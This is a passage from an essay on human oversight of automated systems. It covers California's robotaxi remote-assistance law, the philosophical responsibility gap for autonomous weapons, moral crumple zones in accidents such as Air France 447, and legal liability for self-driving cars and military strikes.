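Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), drops the ratio and instead requires a company to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once. The company must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident in which a car or an official needs them.

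That is a better target than an average because it concerns the peak. But the company works out the peak from its own design and hazard analysis, and the law does not define "immediately". The law also exempts wider network failures outside the company's control, so the staffing duty may not apply if an earthquake takes down the mobile network. In that case, the company must still tell local authorities where its cars are and send technicians to those it cannot move remotely.

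The staffing duty is less strongly enforced than headlines about fines suggest. Cities can seek fines of up to $5,000 or $10,000 when companies fail to send technicians or notify cities, or when cars obstruct emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The main sanction for inadequate staffing in the law itself is that the DMV may not renew or expand the permit of a company that fails to certify compliance. Companies will have to report how fast their technicians arrive, but not how often their cars request remote help or how long the cars wait for it, which are the figures needed to repeat the queue calculation with real data.

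### For and against a fixed ratio

The best argument for a ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting. Companies may fail to meet a duty to respond immediately when it matters most, and outsiders can't predict this while the companies keep their request rates secret. A ratio also forces companies to pay for spare capacity that they otherwise have little reason to buy. When a queue forms, much of the burden falls on ambulance crews, bus passengers and firefighters who have to move the cars. A union representing city workers made this complaint in support of the bill, and Smith writes that first responders are in effect subsidizing the industry.

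Supporters could also point to a study by Bogg and Birrell, which the Assembly committee cites. It found that people supervising automated vehicles did best with five and could handle as many as nine for short periods. With only three, they began to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem and taking over unnecessarily. On that evidence, Cortese's original ratio would have been worse than his revised one.

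But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watched their vehicles continuously, and Waymo's assistants do not, so the finding does not show that 43 cars per person is too many. It would be more relevant to a company whose staff had to watch moving cars and notice mistakes unprompted.

In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), the Reason Foundation objected that the ratio was not tied to the number of help requests per hour, trip or mile, and that it treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. This libertarian think tank opposes much regulation, but the objection is sound. A company whose cars requested help once a week would have to hire as many people per car as one whose cars requested it every ten minutes, so the ratio would give neither company a reason to reduce those requests. The Assembly committee similarly thought it unreasonable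 to write a number based on today's cars into state law.

Staff with little to do tend to become less attentive, as happened with the Predator crews and the volunteers in Cummings's four-hour simulation. In the invented example, one assistant for every five cars means 200 people for 1,000 cars. They could easily handle the blackout, but on an ordinary day each would be busy about 4 percent of the time. A company could keep most of the 200 on other work and call them in when requests surge, but this would work only if they practiced often enough to respond well.

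Cummings, who has also advised the federal road-safety regulator, told Reuters after the blackout that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Such a rule would focus scrutiny on the fleets that can do the most damage if their vehicles all stop at once.

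Such a permit could depend on a test. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. If several hundred real or simulated cars requested help within ten minutes, the officials could time the responses themselves, including the slowest. They would not need the company to reveal how often its cars request help on a normal day.

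## Who answers when an overseen machine does harm

After an accident, relatives, courts and the public want somebody to answer for it, which can mean explaining a decision, paying compensation or accepting punishment. The person watching the machine may have had little power to prevent the harm, even if they seem the obvious one to answer for it. If nobody was watching, it may be unclear who should answer.

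### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software chose to kill them, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's attack, and that armies therefore should not use such machines:

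1. People fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if it learned from experience and did something they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
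5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Philosophers call the problem a *responsibility gap*. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines it as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does, although a human who did the same thing would be responsible.

Sparrow was writing about future machines that revise their own goals and beliefs. He accepted that the weapons of his day were like artillery, whose users take responsibility for the risk of stray shells. His argument therefore does not directly apply to a drone that compares pictures with a stored list of radars.

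He supports the first premise by writing that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who killed them and why. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with the example of a bridge that engineers build to the required standard and an inspector approves, but that a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away. The deaths are nobody's fault, and it was still right to build the bridge. They would accept an autonomous weapon that sometimes kills civilians if it puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if its makers have reduced that risk as far as technology allows.

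Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen. He objects to weapons when *typically* nobody would be answerable for the deaths they cause, so the dispute is partly about how often nobody would be answerable. The bridge also depends on a comparison of risks that nobody has yet made for real autonomous weapons.

The premise about the machine is the least disputed for today's software. Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer in a way that made punishment meaningful, people would have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, so sending machines to war in place of soldiers would no longer avoid such deaths.

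### What a commander can foresee

The premises about programmers and commanders are weaker. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite lesson, arguing that the adults who arm children and lead them into battle are responsible for the killings, just as someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and walks away is responsible for the crash.

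Himmelreich challenges the claim that commanders lack control. On his account, a person controls an outcome if their order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without the order. Suppose a commander can send out a drone that picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. She doesn't control what it hits, but she controls whether people in the area face that risk, because the drone poses no such risk unless she sends it out. If it makes 100 attacks, she should expect about five to hit the wrong target, and it would be strange if she answered for none of them.

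This works for risks the commander knew about. One objection is that a machine that learns may fail in ways nobody predicted. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies that leaders who know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable are responsible for the harm if they deploy it anyway, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks for those responsible in the military chain of command.

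Miller's reply doesn't cover a drone that passed honest trials, performed well for two years and then mistook a new model of ambulance for a rocket launcher. If the testers were careful and the commander had no warning, probably nobody is to blame for that first attack. If investigators report the mistake and the commander still sends the drone where those ambulances operate, she is to blame if it attacks another. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller when armies investigate their errors than when they count every destroyed vehicle as a success.

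Sparrow's conclusion is most convincing for weapons that keep making new kinds of mistakes, as they might if their software kept learning during a mission, and much less so for a drone with fixed software and a short list of targets.

Dividing responsibility can also give everyone an excuse, as in the earlier example of the ambulance in a crowded town, where nobody knew enough to see the danger. The tracing condition is meant to prevent this.

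### The moral crumple zone

When many people share control, blame often falls on whoever was nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology instead, because the operator takes the blame.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, so the operators judged the water level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

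Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports emphasized the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

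American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls pilots in this position "largely totemic humans".

These cases don't show that any company kept a nominal supervisor mainly to absorb blame, though a company could. Elish writes that this shifting of blame may be accidental or intentional. The operators also made mistakes, and the Air France pilots had more than four minutes to correct theirs. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early blame may therefore depend on what the public can see before investigators have finished.

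### What a supervisor must have been able to do

In some legal systems, including Germany's, a person deserves criminal blame only if they could have avoided the wrongful act. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, concludes that this rules out blaming a weapon's operator who had no way to intervene. To intervene, a supervisor needs information that something is wrong, a working control, and enough time and authority to use it, and must be mentally fit for the job. If the supervisor lacks one of these through no choice of their own, the blame should move to whoever removed it or failed to provide it.

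An operator might mark a military truck on the screen and lose the link when the drone is 400 meters away. If a child then runs up to the truck, the operator cannot call the drone off. He is responsible for choosing the truck, a choice judged by what the picture showed at the time, but not for failing to stop the drone in the last 14 seconds. The commander who approved a drone that continues without a link, for use on a street with houses, bears more responsibility. The operator's share grows if he knew that jamming usually began at that distance and saw people moving near the truck.

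A remote supervisor in the eleventh hour of a shift is harder to judge. Suppose she is looking at the right screen but fails to notice a car drifting toward a cyclist. Trying harder might not have helped. If she stayed up all night or refused an offer of relief, she may deserve blame for that earlier choice, as a driver does who sets out exhausted. But tired people judge their own condition badly, and an employee who risks losing her job if she stops has little choice. The manager who set the shift could have shortened it.

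Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, consider the opposite mistake, in which a person overrides a weapon and makes things worse. They would hold that person responsible unless the circumstances justified the override, whatever its result. The same standard should apply to someone who lets the machine continue.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal to write a similar principle into traffic law. The person overseeing a partly automated car would legally be its supervisor, and their liability would depend on whether the car gave adequate alerts and information about the road and its own condition.

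### Responsibility on the road

The Tempe operator's case differs from the tired supervisor's because she could have stopped watching television at any moment. Elish recounts that soon after the crash, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain her reasoning in detail. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

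The operator deserved some of the blame, because she knew the rule about phones and could have followed it. But Uber's managers had removed the second operator, rarely checked the one who remained, and had months to reconsider. Criminal law handles such failures poorly, because many people contribute to them and prosecutors must prove a specific crime beyond reasonable doubt. The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, even though the operator was partly at fault.

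Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla owner had reached for a dropped phone while the car's Autopilot was on. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla came to about $243 million, including punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.

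Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, while an authorized self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is not guilty of an offense such as speeding that arises from how the car drives. They must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" becomes responsible for the driving. Regulators can fine it, order changes or withdraw its authorization, and managers can face prosecution over false or withheld safety information. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

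The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the warning period runs out. If regulators allow too short a period, they could recreate the moral crumple zone, since drivers may still be steering badly when they become legally responsible. The immunity also does not cover Level 2 cars or test cars that need a safety driver, so it would not have protected someone in the Tempe operator's job.

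Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Since July 1, 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which leads to a review by the DMV. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV can act against its permit.

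Both laws put responsibility on a company that can get the software changed. That is probably enough for an illegal U-turn. After a death, a family may also want to know which manager accepted the risk and why, and they won't necessarily learn this from a permit review.

### Commanders and states in war

Under *command responsibility*, a military superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. The basic conditions, according to Spadaro, are that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

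An autonomous weapon does not seem to count as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime and whom the superior could punish, but software cannot form criminal intent and nobody can discipline it. Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate anyway, because a commander can send it forward, withdraw it or restrict where it operates. Spadaro's objection that commanders can do this with any weapon seems right. Command responsibility still applies to the people involved, so a colonel who learns that a drone crew is deliberately attacking civilians must stop the crew and report the crime.

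A commander can be directly guilty of ordering an unlawful attack with any weapon. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless might escape conviction. The same gap exists with human crews. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded the attack was unintentional.

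Under *state responsibility*, a country is responsible for what its armed forces do and must make amends for unlawful harm, whether or not a guilty individual is found. This suits mistakes by machines, but not every mistaken attack is unlawful, and victims usually need their own government to press a claim. A state may also pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed in the Vincennes's shooting down of Flight 655.

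Simpson and Müller point out that the owner of a risky product may owe compensation without deserving blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states likewise pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons in war, even if no individual acted willfully. That would help victims, but a rich state could treat the payments as a routine expense.

### Whether somebody has to be watching

Supporters of live oversight can argue that only a person present at the time can answer for what nobody foresaw. Sparrow thought requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid his problem for a while. Seumas Miller would prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop but accept some with a human on the loop under strict conditions.

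A gunner is responsible for firing a shell that nobody can recall, so Jensen and Sharp's view that a commander cannot answer for a weapon without an off switch seems too strong. A commander whose weapon has no off switch needs better reasons to launch it, and should answer for launching without them. However, a person who approves an attack may not be fully responsible for it. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot must trust the display, it is unclear how far he is responsible for acting on a false label.

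A recorded decision made before launch can be enough to hold someone responsible if they understood the main risks, were free to refuse and set limits that cover what happened. The record should therefore include what the person knew, as well as the boundaries and times on Carey's map. A commander who spent an hour studying an empty plateau may be more responsible for the attack there than an operator who approved the attack in four seconds.

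But signing an order can't make a commander responsible for much that they had no way to foresee. A drone that hunts across a city for a week will meet situations that the commander never considered. Someone can be responsible for those attacks only if they can judge each one just before it happens and stop it. Prosecutors could charge a supervisor who lacked the time, evidence or communication link to do so, but that supervisor would not have made the decision either.
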